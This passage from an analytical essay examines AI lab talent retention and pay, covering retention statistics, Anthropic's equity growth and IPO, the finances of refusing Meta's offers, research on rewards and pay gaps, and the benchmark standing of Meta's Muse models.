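Well-known names can also make losses look worse than they are. Zeki Data found that 13 of the 29 people listed on the main AlphaFold paper, or 45%, had left DeepMind. But the paper appeared in 2021, and at a constant rate over five years, that means losing about 11% of those remaining each year, which is low for this industry.

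Zeki also found that 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Meta, which had mainly pursued OpenAI's staff in 2025, was therefore still recruiting well from DeepMind a year after its most publicised offers.

### Retention before Meta's campaign

Comparing how well labs keep their staff requires a count of everyone, not stories about individuals. The most quoted count comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million careers to help the companies it invests in recruit. It calculated what share of the people each lab had hired at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. The second column below converts this share into the constant yearly loss rate that would give the same result.

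| Employer | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire published these figures on 20 May 2025, a few weeks before Meta made its largest offers, so they don't measure how well any lab kept its staff once those offers came. They show that OpenAI was already losing people faster than Anthropic and DeepMind. Meta's success in hiring from OpenAI may therefore be partly due to an existing retention problem.

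The figures come from LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and may not update for months after changing jobs. Meta's figure covers the whole company, including advertising engineers and sales staff, because its AI researchers don't have a separate LinkedIn page. Anthropic was also small in 2023. If SignalFire followed 150 people there, for example, three more departures would have eliminated its lead over DeepMind. The gap of 13 percentage points between Anthropic and OpenAI is much harder to attribute to chance.

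SignalFire credits Anthropic's result to its culture and the autonomy it gives staff, but SignalFire's data record only when people left, not why. Anthropic's employees also held shares that were rising quickly in value, and many would have lost unvested equity by leaving.

### Why flows between labs mislead

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1. These ratios depend heavily on the labs' sizes, so they are not direct measures of how attractive each lab is.

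The ratio of moves between two labs depends partly on their sizes. If 80 engineers a year leave a lab of 3,000 for a lab of 1,000, and 10 move the other way, the ratio is 8 to 1. But the large lab has lost 2.7% of its engineers to its rival and the small one has lost 1%, so the ratio of the loss rates is under 3 to 1. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff explained some of the imbalance, but it didn't publish a corrected figure.

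A similar problem affects Zeki's ratio of arrivals to departures. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. Zeki's count of 20,900 people includes research scientists, engineers and other technical staff but excludes managers, executives and interns. It may also miss people with no public profile.

A growing lab gets a high ratio of hires to departures whether or not its staff are content. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 10% of them in a year. One replaces the 100 who left and stays the same size, so its ratio is 1 to 1. The other doubles to 2,000, so it has to hire 1,100 people and its ratio is 11 to 1, even though its staff were just as likely to leave.

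In general, if a lab loses a share *a* of its starting headcount in a year and grows by a share *g*, the ratio is

*r* = 1 + *g*/*a*

and anyone who knows the growth rate can work back to the share who left:

*a* = *g*/(*r* − 1)

According to Zeki, Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by about 97%. Combined with the ratios for 2025, those rates imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting headcount that year and OpenAI about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years, but they are still more informative than the ratios alone. Anthropic's ratio is almost four times OpenAI's, but its staff were about a third as likely to leave.

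These results are close to SignalFire's yearly equivalents of 11% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI, though the two datasets cover different people and years. Together they are good evidence that Anthropic kept its staff better than OpenAI both before and during Meta's campaign, even though it refused to match individual offers. The comparison may slightly overstate Anthropic's advantage, since a lab that more than doubles each year has many new employees who have had little time to become unhappy.

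DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026, but slower growth alone could explain the fall. By the same formula, a lab that lost 10% of its people every year would show the same drop if its growth slowed from 110% a year to 10%. DeepMind's staff may well have become more likely to leave, as the exits of 2026 suggest, but the fall in the ratio doesn't prove it.

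### Meta after the campaign

The data firm People in AI counted 778 research scientists hired by Meta and 785 lost in the year to August 2026. These figures differ from Zeki's ratio of 3 to 1, but both could be roughly right, because Zeki's count includes engineers and covers all of 2025, when Meta was hiring fast. 宁明亮Seerning, whose commentary relays the People in AI figures, warns that the firm identified research scientists by keyword, so its figures allow only a rough comparison between companies.

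*People in AI* put the 785 departures at about 19% of Meta's research scientists, the highest rate among four frontier labs, which implies a pool of about 4,100 people. If all of TBD Lab's 50 or so members had resigned, they would have made up only about 6% of the departures. The rate is therefore very weak evidence about the recruits with the largest packages, although writers often use it to judge them.

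Meta's 19% is hard to compare with the rate at a fast-growing lab because the result depends on which headcount is used. In the same count, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% in the year, and nearly three-quarters of them had joined within the previous twelve months. Suppose Anthropic had 100 researchers at the start and 250 at the end. If three-quarters of the 250 were new, only about 62 of the original 100 remained and 38 had left. That loss is 38% of the starting headcount, which is twice Meta's rate, but 15% of the final headcount, which is slightly lower than Meta's.

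A loss of 38% would also conflict with the 7% that Zeki's figures imply. Some of the researchers counted as lost may never have left, since one who changes her LinkedIn title from "research scientist" to "member of technical staff" could drop out of a keyword search. The discrepancy is a good reason not to rely heavily on any one of these counts.

Some people who left Meta did not choose to go. In June 2026, Orosz wrote in *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* that the company had forced engineers to label data before a round of layoffs. Meta also hired the team behind Virtue AI, an AI safety start-up, that month, including its co-founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. It dismissed them about three months later. A spokesperson said "the arrangement didn’t work out as planned" (Gold, 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*). Stone blamed a clash of working styles (전, 2026,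 *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속*). A database would list the Virtue AI team as departures, as it would Tulloch, even though Meta ended the arrangement.

Meta's spending produced much clearer results in recruitment than in retention. After the campaign, its research scientists left at a rate of about 19% a year. SignalFire's earlier figure for the whole company was equivalent to 20%. Because the groups differ, the comparison can't rule out a small improvement, but it gives no sign of a large one. Tulloch and Yu, two of the top recruits, both left within about 14 months, though reporters have not followed most of the others. Large unvested packages may have kept some of their colleagues at Meta longer, but Anthropic kept a larger share of its people without matching Meta's offers.

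## Whether those who refused gave up money

Anthropic's shares have risen so much since the summer of 2025 that some of its researchers probably became richer by turning Meta down, though they couldn't have known this when they refused. How much a refusal cost them therefore depends on whether one values their shares at the price at the time, the price they could reasonably have expected, or the price the shares later fetched.

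### How much Anthropic's shares rose

An employee's stake grows more slowly than the company's valuation, because the company keeps issuing new shares to investors and staff. Each existing share then represents a smaller part of the company, which is called dilution. The later value of a grant is

later value = grant × (later valuation ÷ earlier valuation) × (1 − dilution)

Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion in May 2026, 15.7 times as much. With 20% dilution, a $10 million grant would have grown to about $126 million.

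The actual dilution was greater. *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private companies' shares, lists the price per share investors paid in each funding round. The share price rose from $56.09 to $589.01, or 10.5 times, which implies dilution of about a third and makes the grant worth $105 million. The share price already reflects dilution, so the table uses it to value the grant at each date.

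| Date | Valuation | Price per share | Value of a $10 million grant from March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $56.09 | $10 million |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $140.97 | $25 million |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $259.14 | $46 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $589.01 | $105 million |
| November 2026 (listing) | $1.5 trillion | $830 | $148 million |

Anthropic (2026) set the offer price at $83 a share. The table shows $830 because the company had split each share into ten that September, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026).

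The earlier figures slightly overstate the value of an employee's stake. Investors in private rounds bought preferred shares, whose holders get their money back first if the company is sold for a low price. Employees' ordinary shares lacked that protection. Many employees also held options, so they had to pay for their shares, but this made little difference by the time of the listing. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options, at an average exercise price of $2.91, and 1.1 billion other share awards. At the offer price, the average option was worth about $80.

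OpenAI's valuation rose more slowly than Anthropic's over the months when Meta was recruiting. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and $500 billion that October, so a $10 million equity grant would have grown to less than $17 million even without dilution. An OpenAI researcher was therefore less likely than an Anthropic researcher to gain financially by refusing Meta.

### Anthropic shares against a Meta package

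Suppose that in July 2025 Meta offers the $100 million package described earlier to the researcher who received $10 million in Anthropic shares that March. The package includes $90 million in shares, a signing bonus of $8 million and $2 million in salary over four years. Anthropic would pay her a similar salary, so she is comparing the other $98 million from Meta with her Anthropic shares. She would forfeit all of those shares by leaving, because she hasn't finished her first year.

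If she stayed at Anthropic, she was 20 months into her 48-month vesting schedule when the company listed in November 2026, and her vested shares were worth about $62 million. At Meta she would have had $38 million by then from the signing bonus and a third of the shares, if Meta's share price hadn't changed. Over the full four years, at the same prices, she would receive $148 million from Anthropic and $98 million from Meta. Meta's share price would have to rise by about 56% to close that gap.

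The result depends heavily on the size of her grant and of the offer. With $2 million in Anthropic shares instead of $10 million, she would end up with about $30 million, which is $68 million less than if she had left. Someone who refused $250 million, the reported maximum of Matt Deitke's package, to keep a $10 million grant would also have given up money. Vesting terms also matter. If all her Meta shares had vested immediately, as Fortune reported of some top packages, she would have had $98 million within weeks.

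Only unvested shares count in this comparison, because an employee who leaves keeps her vested shares. An early Anthropic employee might have had $50 million in vested shares and only $3 million still to vest. The rise in the share price made her very rich, but she would have kept nearly all of that money if she had gone to Meta. Her refusal is therefore stronger evidence of a non-financial motive than her total wealth suggests.

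### What she could have expected in July 2025

By July 2025 Anthropic's share price had already risen fivefold in less than two years, from $11.23 in May 2023 to $56.09. The rise wasn't steady, and investors paid $30 in both October 2023 and March 2024. Annualised revenue grew from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $1.4 billion a few months later, according to McKay in *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. By the end of July, Dario Amodei put it at about $4.5 billion. A researcher who knew this could reasonably expect the next investors to pay considerably more than $56.09.

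She also had reason to worry. Anthropic was four years old, still spent more cash than it took in, and competed with companies that could pay for computing out of enormous profits. The danger remained even in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei at that time called the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible".

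Suppose she gave her shares a 20% chance of becoming worthless, a 40% chance of keeping their value, a 30% chance of tripling and a 10% chance of rising tenfold. Their expected value would be 2.3 times their current value, or $23 million. These odds are invented, but they are fairly optimistic for a company whose value had just risen fivefold.

A cautious person would value that gamble at less than $23 million. If she has $5 million in savings, and each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her, she would accept about $14 million in cash instead. If she also couldn't sell the shares for years, she would accept even less.

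The table sets out what she gave up by refusing Meta's $98 million, depending on how one values her Anthropic shares.

| Basis for valuing her shares | Value of her shares | Result of refusing Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Latest price investors had paid in July 2025 | $10 million | Gives up $88 million |
| The invented odds, ignoring risk | $23 million | Gives up $75 million |
| Offer price in November 2026 | $148 million | Gains $50 million |

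Her motives in July 2025 could depend only on what she believed then, so the last row doesn't show whether she was willing to make a sacrifice. She had to expect her shares to rise almost tenfold on average to think she was giving up nothing. That would have made Anthropic worth at least $600 billion, or about $900 billion with the dilution that actually occurred. Few investors would have assumed this at the time, though some people at AI labs expected the technology to transform the economy within a few years.

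Most of the people Meta approached probably received much smaller offers. If Meta had offered $20 million over four years, a researcher who ignored risk would have done better financially to stay at Anthropic, given the invented odds. Refusals of the largest packages are therefore much stronger evidence of a sacrifice than the fact that most people stayed.

### Chances to sell

Anthropic arranged its first buyback of employees' shares in 2025, at the March price of $56.09. McKay, citing a report in The Information, writes that current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years could sell up to a fifth of their equity, with a limit of $2 million each. Under that limit, someone with $50 million in shares could sell only 4% of them. The researcher who received her grant that March would have had no shares to sell.

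The buyback made Anthropic's shares more credible as pay because some employees had now turned theirs into cash, though most of their wealth still depended on the company. Former employees could also take part, so people didn't have to stay at Anthropic to sell.

The next known sale was the tender offer that Anthropic was preparing in February 2026, at a valuation of $350 billion before that month's new investment. Employees sold less than the $6 billion in shares that investors wanted to buy because they preferred to keep their shares until the company listed, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*. This is the best available evidence of what employees expected, since many chose to wait for a higher price when they could have sold at more than four times the price of a year earlier. If the sale used the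 price of the February funding round, each $1 million in shares they kept was worth $3.2 million at the listing.

Their choice to keep their shares shows confidence in early 2026, after two large rises, but doesn't prove that they were equally confident when Meta called in July 2025. Some may also have kept them for tax reasons, or because they didn't need more cash. Still, their choice makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's staff didn't care what their shares would be worth.

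Since the listing, employees other than the founders have been able to sell their shares in stages. They could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% once Anthropic has reported its results for 2026, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. They will have to keep the other 55% for longer.

### Whether Anthropic pays the most

The Next Web gave no figures to support the claim that Anthropic pays more than any other lab. In August 2026, Anthropic advertised staff software engineer jobs at $320,000 to $405,000 a year before equity, Fore reported. A year earlier, Meta's base salaries for software engineers had gone as high as $480,000. The jobs may not be equally senior, but Anthropic has no obvious lead in salary, so any lead must come from equity.

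Employees' equity was worth about $232 billion at the offer price, an average of $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The average is misleading because early employees hold a large part of the total. Cameron cites a Hill.com estimate that 600 of them had more than $100 million each, while Fore cites CNBC's figure of at least 400. Hill.com also estimated that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million. If that is right and they all still work there, the typical employee had a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average.

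The $44 million is the value that old grants have grown to, not the amount Anthropic chose to pay. A grant of $3 million in March 2025 would have been worth $44 million at the listing. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock per employee in 2025 covers a single year's awards, so comparing it with Anthropic's $44 million would greatly exaggerate the difference in pay. A fair comparison would use the value of new grants on the day each lab made them, for people in similar jobs.

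*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives an even larger figure, putting the staff's gain at $430 billion "overnight" in its headline. The total probably includes the seven founders, whose stakes were together worth about $140 billion at the offer price, and uses the higher closing price on the first day of trading. Much of that wealth existed before the listing, since investors had already paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May.

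The evidence shows only that Anthropic's earlier recruits did extremely well. Someone who joins today receives shares at today's price, so Anthropic's value would have to rise from about $1.5 trillion to more than $20 trillion for them to match the gain of someone who joined in March 2025. Anthropic plausibly still makes the best offers now, because a company with highly valued shares can give recruits a lot of equity without spending cash.

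### Why mission and equity are hard to separate

Amodei has said that people stay at Anthropic because they believe in both its mission and its equity. This explanation is more convincing than his claim that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, because it includes a financial motive, which is less flattering to his staff. It leaves unclear how much each belief contributes.

Let *G* be the current value of a researcher's unvested shares, *q* the multiple by which she expects them to rise on average, and *M* the value of a rival's package. Let *θ* be what she would pay to stay for reasons other than money, including the mission, her colleagues and her freedom to choose projects. Ignoring risk, she stays if

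*qG* + *θ* ≥ *M*

so an outsider who sees her stay can infer only that

*θ* ≥ *M* − *qG*

In the example, her other reasons for staying must be worth at least $88 million to her if she expects the share price not to change, but they could be worth nothing if she expects it to rise tenfold. Outsiders don't know what she expects, and a rising price makes high expectations more likely.

The two beliefs also tend to go together. A researcher who expects Anthropic to build extremely powerful AI has reason to think both that its approach to safety matters enormously and that its shares will be very valuable. She may not know which belief keeps her at the company.

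Older evidence suggests that rising share prices weren't the only reason Anthropic kept people. Its share price rose by 87% between October 2023 and March 2025. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's valuation went from about $86 billion to $300 billion, and its employees' stakes would have had to be diluted by almost half to bring their gain down to 87%. OpenAI's staff had therefore probably gained at least as much from their shares, yet SignalFire's figures from May 2025 show that OpenAI was losing people faster. Something else must have made a difference, though it could as easily have been the turmoil over Altman's dismissal or better working conditions at Anthropic as Anthropic's mission.

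### What would separate them

Refusals by people who hold no shares in their employer would be more informative. A researcher at a university or charity who turns down Meta isn't waiting for her employer to go public. Ilya Sutskever was in a similar position when he turned down higher pay to join OpenAI, which gave its staff no stock at the time. Even without shares, a researcher may hope that working at a famous laboratory will lead to a better-paid job later.

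Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80% of their equity, but they still have a reason to want the share price to rise, because they could then give more to good causes. An employee who sells as many shares as she can and then refuses a higher offer from a rival gives better evidence that she isn't staying because she expects the price to rise.

Sudden jumps in the share price offer another way to test whether equity or the mission keeps people at Anthropic. A researcher who joined in early May 2026 and received $5 million in shares at the February price of $259.14 would have held $16 million at the listing. A colleague who joined in June and received the same sum at $589.01 would have held $7 million. The two would probably have felt similarly about the mission, having joined weeks apart, but the first would have had more than twice as much to lose by leaving. If equity keeps people,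 the June recruits should leave more often than the May recruits when rivals make similar offers, whereas if the mission keeps them, both groups should leave at about the same rate.

A lasting fall in value would test more people. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $81.91, below the offer price, on 24 November (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026). They had fallen 16% in less than a week, but by 4 December they were back at $91.88 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026). Such a brief fall had little effect on long-serving employees' reasons to stay. Even at $81.91, the $10 million grant from March 2025 was worth $146 million.

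A much larger fall is possible. The investor Tomasz Tunguz pointed out in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) that Anthropic has $637 billion in computing commitments and no guarantee that its customers will stay. If the price halved from $83, the unvested part of the March 2025 grant would fall from $86 million to $43 million, and a rival could beat it with $50 million. Employees who refused such an offer and didn't expect the price to recover would be giving up money for something else.

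The cause of the fall would also matter. If Anthropic's shares fell because its models had dropped behind, employees might leave because they no longer thought it could influence how AI develops, and not only because their equity was worth less. A fall across the whole stock market would avoid that problem, but it would also reduce the value of the shares that Meta and other rivals could offer.

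## Whether very high pay changes how people work, and what Meta got for it

A researcher may join a lab for the money, the mission or the chips, but the lab benefits only if she then does good work. Hiring her away with very high pay could make that less likely. The money might weaken her interest in the research, she might do worse without her old colleagues, and new colleagues who earn far less might resent her. Nobody has tested these effects on people with nine-figure packages, so the evidence comes from people in very different jobs.

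### Interest in the work

Psychologists call the wish to do something for its own sake intrinsic motivation. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, and half of them receive a reward. The experimenter then leaves everyone alone with the puzzle and some magazines, and secretly times how long they keep working on the puzzle. If the people who were rewarded stop sooner, the reward has probably made them less interested in it.

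Deci, Koestner and Ryan combined 128 studies of this kind in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). They expressed each effect as

*d* = (average with reward − average without) ÷ standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. For time spent on the task, *d* was −0.40 when people got the reward for working on it, −0.36 when they got it for finishing and −0.28 when they got it for doing well. Suppose people without a reward spend four minutes on the puzzle on average, with a standard deviation of two and a half minutes. A *d* of −0.40 means that those with a reward spend one minute less. What people said about their interest changed by less than half as much, and praise made them more interested.

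Other psychologists, reading the same literature, concluded that rewards generally do no harm. In *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) found that rewards made people more interested in dull tasks. On interesting tasks, only tangible rewards that people expected in advance and that had little to do with how well they did caused harm. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* that an earlier analysis by Cameron and Pierce was seriously flawed, partly because it mixed in dull tasks, in which people have little interest to lose. Still, both sides found that some rewards reduce interest in work people already enjoy. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), a review that considers the harm overstated, points out that Deci also helped to develop a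 later theory in which rewards can strengthen motivation under certain conditions.

It is hard to say how these results apply to a guaranteed pay package. Deci and colleagues found little harm from rewards given just for turning up, which a salary resembles. But a researcher expects the package, and it depends little on the quality of her work, which matches Cameron and colleagues' description of a harmful reward. The experiments also used small rewards, and most measured interest over minutes rather than years.

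Being rich may affect how people work more than the reward itself does, because someone with $100 million doesn't need to work. Lottery winners give some idea of the effect. David Cesarini and three colleagues found in 2017 that Swedish winners reduced their yearly earnings by about 1.1% of the prize, or about $11,000 for a $1 million prize, so most winners kept working. None of the prizes came close to $100 million, though, and most winners probably enjoyed their jobs less than leading researchers do.

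### Large bonuses and difficult tasks

The best-known evidence that pay makes people work harder comes from Safelite Glass, an American company that replaced car windscreens. In 1994 and 1995 it switched its fitters from hourly wages to pay per windscreen, with a guaranteed minimum. Lazear (1996) found in *Performance Pay and Productivity* that output per worker rose by 20% to 36%, depending on what he held constant. In the version he published in 2000, the total rise was 44%. About half came from the same people fitting more windscreens, and much of the rest from better workers joining.

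Safelite could count windscreens and make a fitter redo a bad job, whereas a lab can't easily measure what a researcher contributes. Safelite's new pay scheme also appealed mainly to fast workers, because slow ones had nothing to gain from it, but a guaranteed package appeals just as much to a researcher who privately expects to do badly. Any similar effect at Meta would have to come from the parts of a package that depend on performance.

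Large performance bonuses may make people do worse at work that requires thought. In *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2005), Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues asked 87 people in rural India to play six games that tested memory, concentration or dexterity, and randomly assigned each person a small, medium or very large reward. The largest possible payment for all six games was close to half a year's average spending in the area. People in the top group earned about 20% of the maximum available to them, compared with about 36% in the other two groups. In another experiment, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students who could earn $300 instead of $30 pressed keys faster but did worse at adding numbers. Ariely and colleagues think that people under great pressure concentrate too hard or worry about losing the money.

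Each group in India had only about 29 people, and a much larger experiment did not find the same harm. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that people often get wrong because they trust a first impression. They offered some students nothing for a correct answer, some a normal laboratory payment and some a very large sum. Students offered the very large sum took 40% longer but did only slightly better or no better. The tasks were different, so the results don't contradict each other, and very large rewards didn't produce much better thinking in either experiment.

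A guaranteed package puts less pressure on a researcher than these bonuses did, because one bad afternoon doesn't cost her half a year's income and she has years to get used to the money. The pressure could return if half of her shares depend on a performance review.

### Freedom to fail

A guarantee might even help research if it lets people try ideas that will probably fail. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding biologists, according to MIT News. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a non-profit, funds scientists to follow their own ideas for five years at a time and tolerates early failure. The main grants from the US National Institutes of Health are shorter and fund a specified project.

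The three economists compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with similar scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. The institute's funding raised the number of papers its investigators published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. As one would expect of people who take more risks, the investigators also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than anything they had written before.

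The institute may have chosen scientists who were about to do exceptional work, even though the economists compared them with scientists who had similar earlier records. It also provided research money and independence rather than personal wealth, so the result supports giving researchers time and freedom more than paying them $100 million. OpenAI had a similar aim when it abolished its vesting cliff, which cost far less than Meta's largest offers.

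### Stars who change employers

Some of what makes a researcher productive stays behind when she leaves. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda studied this in "Can They Take It With Them?" (2008) by following 1,053 star analysts at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts advise investors on which shares to buy, and *Institutional Investor* magazine ranks them each year by polling their clients.

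Star analysts who moved to another bank did worse immediately, and the effect lasted at least five years. The drop was largest for those who moved alone or to a weaker bank. Those who moved between equally good banks did worse for two years. Analysts who brought colleagues with them, or moved to a better bank, showed no significant decline. In an earlier article for managers, Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria reported that 46% of the analysts did poorly in the year after moving, and that their performance fell by about 20% on average. The hiring bank's share price fell by an average of 0.74% when it announced the hire, apparently because investors thought banks overpaid for stars.

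If pay were guaranteed, the new employer would bear the loss when a researcher performed worse after moving. Suppose a researcher adds $60 million a year in value at her old lab, and a rival hires her for $50 million a year, expecting to gain $10 million. If her performance falls by 20%, she adds $48 million, and the rival loses $2 million a year.

The rankings may exaggerate how much worse the analysts became. Douglas Emery and Xi Li found in 2009 that an analyst's place in the *Institutional Investor* rankings depended more on how well investors knew the analyst than on the quality of the analyst's forecasts. A star who joined a bank with fewer clients could therefore lose votes without doing worse work. Evidence on inventors, whose work is closer to AI research, suggests that moving can help. Karin Hoisl surveyed more than 3,000 German inventors for a 2007 study and found that moving increased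 how many patents they produced, perhaps because they found employers who suited them better.

Meta reduced the risk that its hires would perform worse after moving by recruiting people who already knew one another, such as the three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office. But its AI division was weaker than OpenAI's in mid-2025, and in Groysberg's study the analysts who moved to weaker banks suffered most. Researchers may also depend on their lab's software and data even more than analysts depend on a bank's sales staff. However, Meta could give researchers more chips than they had before, and no analyst in the study gained anything comparable.

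### Pay gaps between colleagues

In "Inequality at Work" (2012), David Card, Alexandre Mas, Enrico Moretti and Emmanuel Saez studied pay gaps using a newspaper's website that listed the salaries of California's public employees. They told a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed both those they had told and those they hadn't.

Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who heard about the website were less satisfied with their pay and more likely to say they would look for another job. Among people who earned more than the median, those who heard about it were no happier. The study mainly measured what people felt and intended, not how well they worked.

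In a 2018 study of factory workers in India, Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani compared teams in which everyone earned the same wage with teams in which wages differed slightly. Workers who earned less than their teammates produced less, and their attendance fell by 18 percentage points, even though they lost a day's pay for each day they missed. These effects disappeared when workers could easily see that the better-paid person produced more.

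People may also respond to a pay gap by working harder to reach the higher pay themselves. Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia told employees of a large Asian bank what others there earned. Employees who learned that their managers earned 10% more than expected worked about 1.5% longer hours, perhaps because they hoped for promotion. Those who learned the same about colleagues at their own level worked about 9% less.

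These results suggest that Meta's offers were more likely to cause resentment than its executives' pay. A research scientist on $400,000 a year could see someone like Matt Deitke as a colleague, and she couldn't easily check whether he produced more than she did, because it is hard to trace a model's quality to one person. But the gap at Meta was far larger than any in these studies, where people compared ordinary salaries. Nobody knows whether resentment keeps growing with the gap, or whether people stop comparing themselves with someone who earns 150 times as much.

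### Reorganisations, job cuts and friction at Meta

Meta divided its new superintelligence division into four groups in August 2025, less than two months after creating it. The groups were TBD Lab, FAIR, and two others that handled products and infrastructure. Reuters, citing The Information, called this the fourth overhaul of Meta's AI work in six months. Repeated reorganizations can disrupt work regardless of pay, because people lose time learning whom to ask and which projects will survive.

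That October, Axios reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs in the division, across FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups. CNBC reported that just under 3,000 people remained, so about one in six had lost their jobs. Wang told staff in a memo that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision and that each person would be "more load-bearing". TBD Lab lost no jobs and continued to hire. Employees who kept their jobs elsewhere in the division could reasonably conclude that the company valued the new recruits more than its longtime staff.

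Yann LeCun gave a similar account of how Meta had treated its older teams. He told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun had left Meta after losing influence there, so he was not a neutral source.

In December 2025 the New York Times reported a dispute between Wang and two long-serving executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth. Cox and Bosworth wanted the new model to help improve Meta's social media feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google before working on products. The dispute, as the newspaper described it, could have happened even if Wang's team had earned ordinary salaries, so it is not good evidence that pay gaps caused the trouble. High pay may still have made the two executives more impatient for results.

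### How good Meta's models are

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the new division's first model and Meta's first new model since Llama 4 a year earlier. It was also the first whose weights, the numbers that define a trained model, Meta did not release. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth on the independent testing company's index, which combines many tests. According to *Life After Llama*, it led some tests on health and on combining text with images, but was weaker at programming and at doing long tasks without help.

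Meta's models improved quickly over the summer. By August, Muse Spark 1.2 ranked fifth on a test of professional work, with a score 260 points higher than a month earlier (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In September, Meta said it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, 2026). *Muse Spark 1.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) largely supports this claim, since only two models, both from Anthropic, scored higher than the strongest version. Only Meta's partners could use that version, but the one on general release scored just one point lower.

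On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Meta said in *Muse Wonder* (2026) that it had gone from "rebuilding our stack from first principles to pushing the frontier" in 14 months. The table shows how Meta's main models did when Artificial Analysis reported on them.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | 52 | Fourth |
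| 10 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 9 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5 |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 (strongest version) | 62 | Third |
| 9 November | Muse Wonder | 44 | Behind the best models of at least four other labs |

The scores in different rows are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones. For example, the original Muse Spark's score had fallen from 52 to 43 by July, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026). Muse Spark 1.1 therefore scored 8 points higher than the original on the same tests, although its row shows a lower number.

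Muse Wonder is in a much weaker position than Muse Spark 1.3 was in September. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44 points. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on 18 November and still came third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had scored 46 in October. Meta therefore ranked fifth at best among the labs.

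Rivals' new models explain part of the fall. The index also changed on 27 October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) added new tests of programming and scientific work and began basing most of the score on tests with secret questions or answers. Muse Spark 1.3 scores 36 on the new index, slightly below the median of 38 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)*. A model that does much worse on new tests may have learned to do well on the old kind without becoming as capable in general. Consistent with this, Meta reported that Muse Wonder Full does better on unfamiliar tasks than Muse Spark 1.3's pattern of scores would predict.

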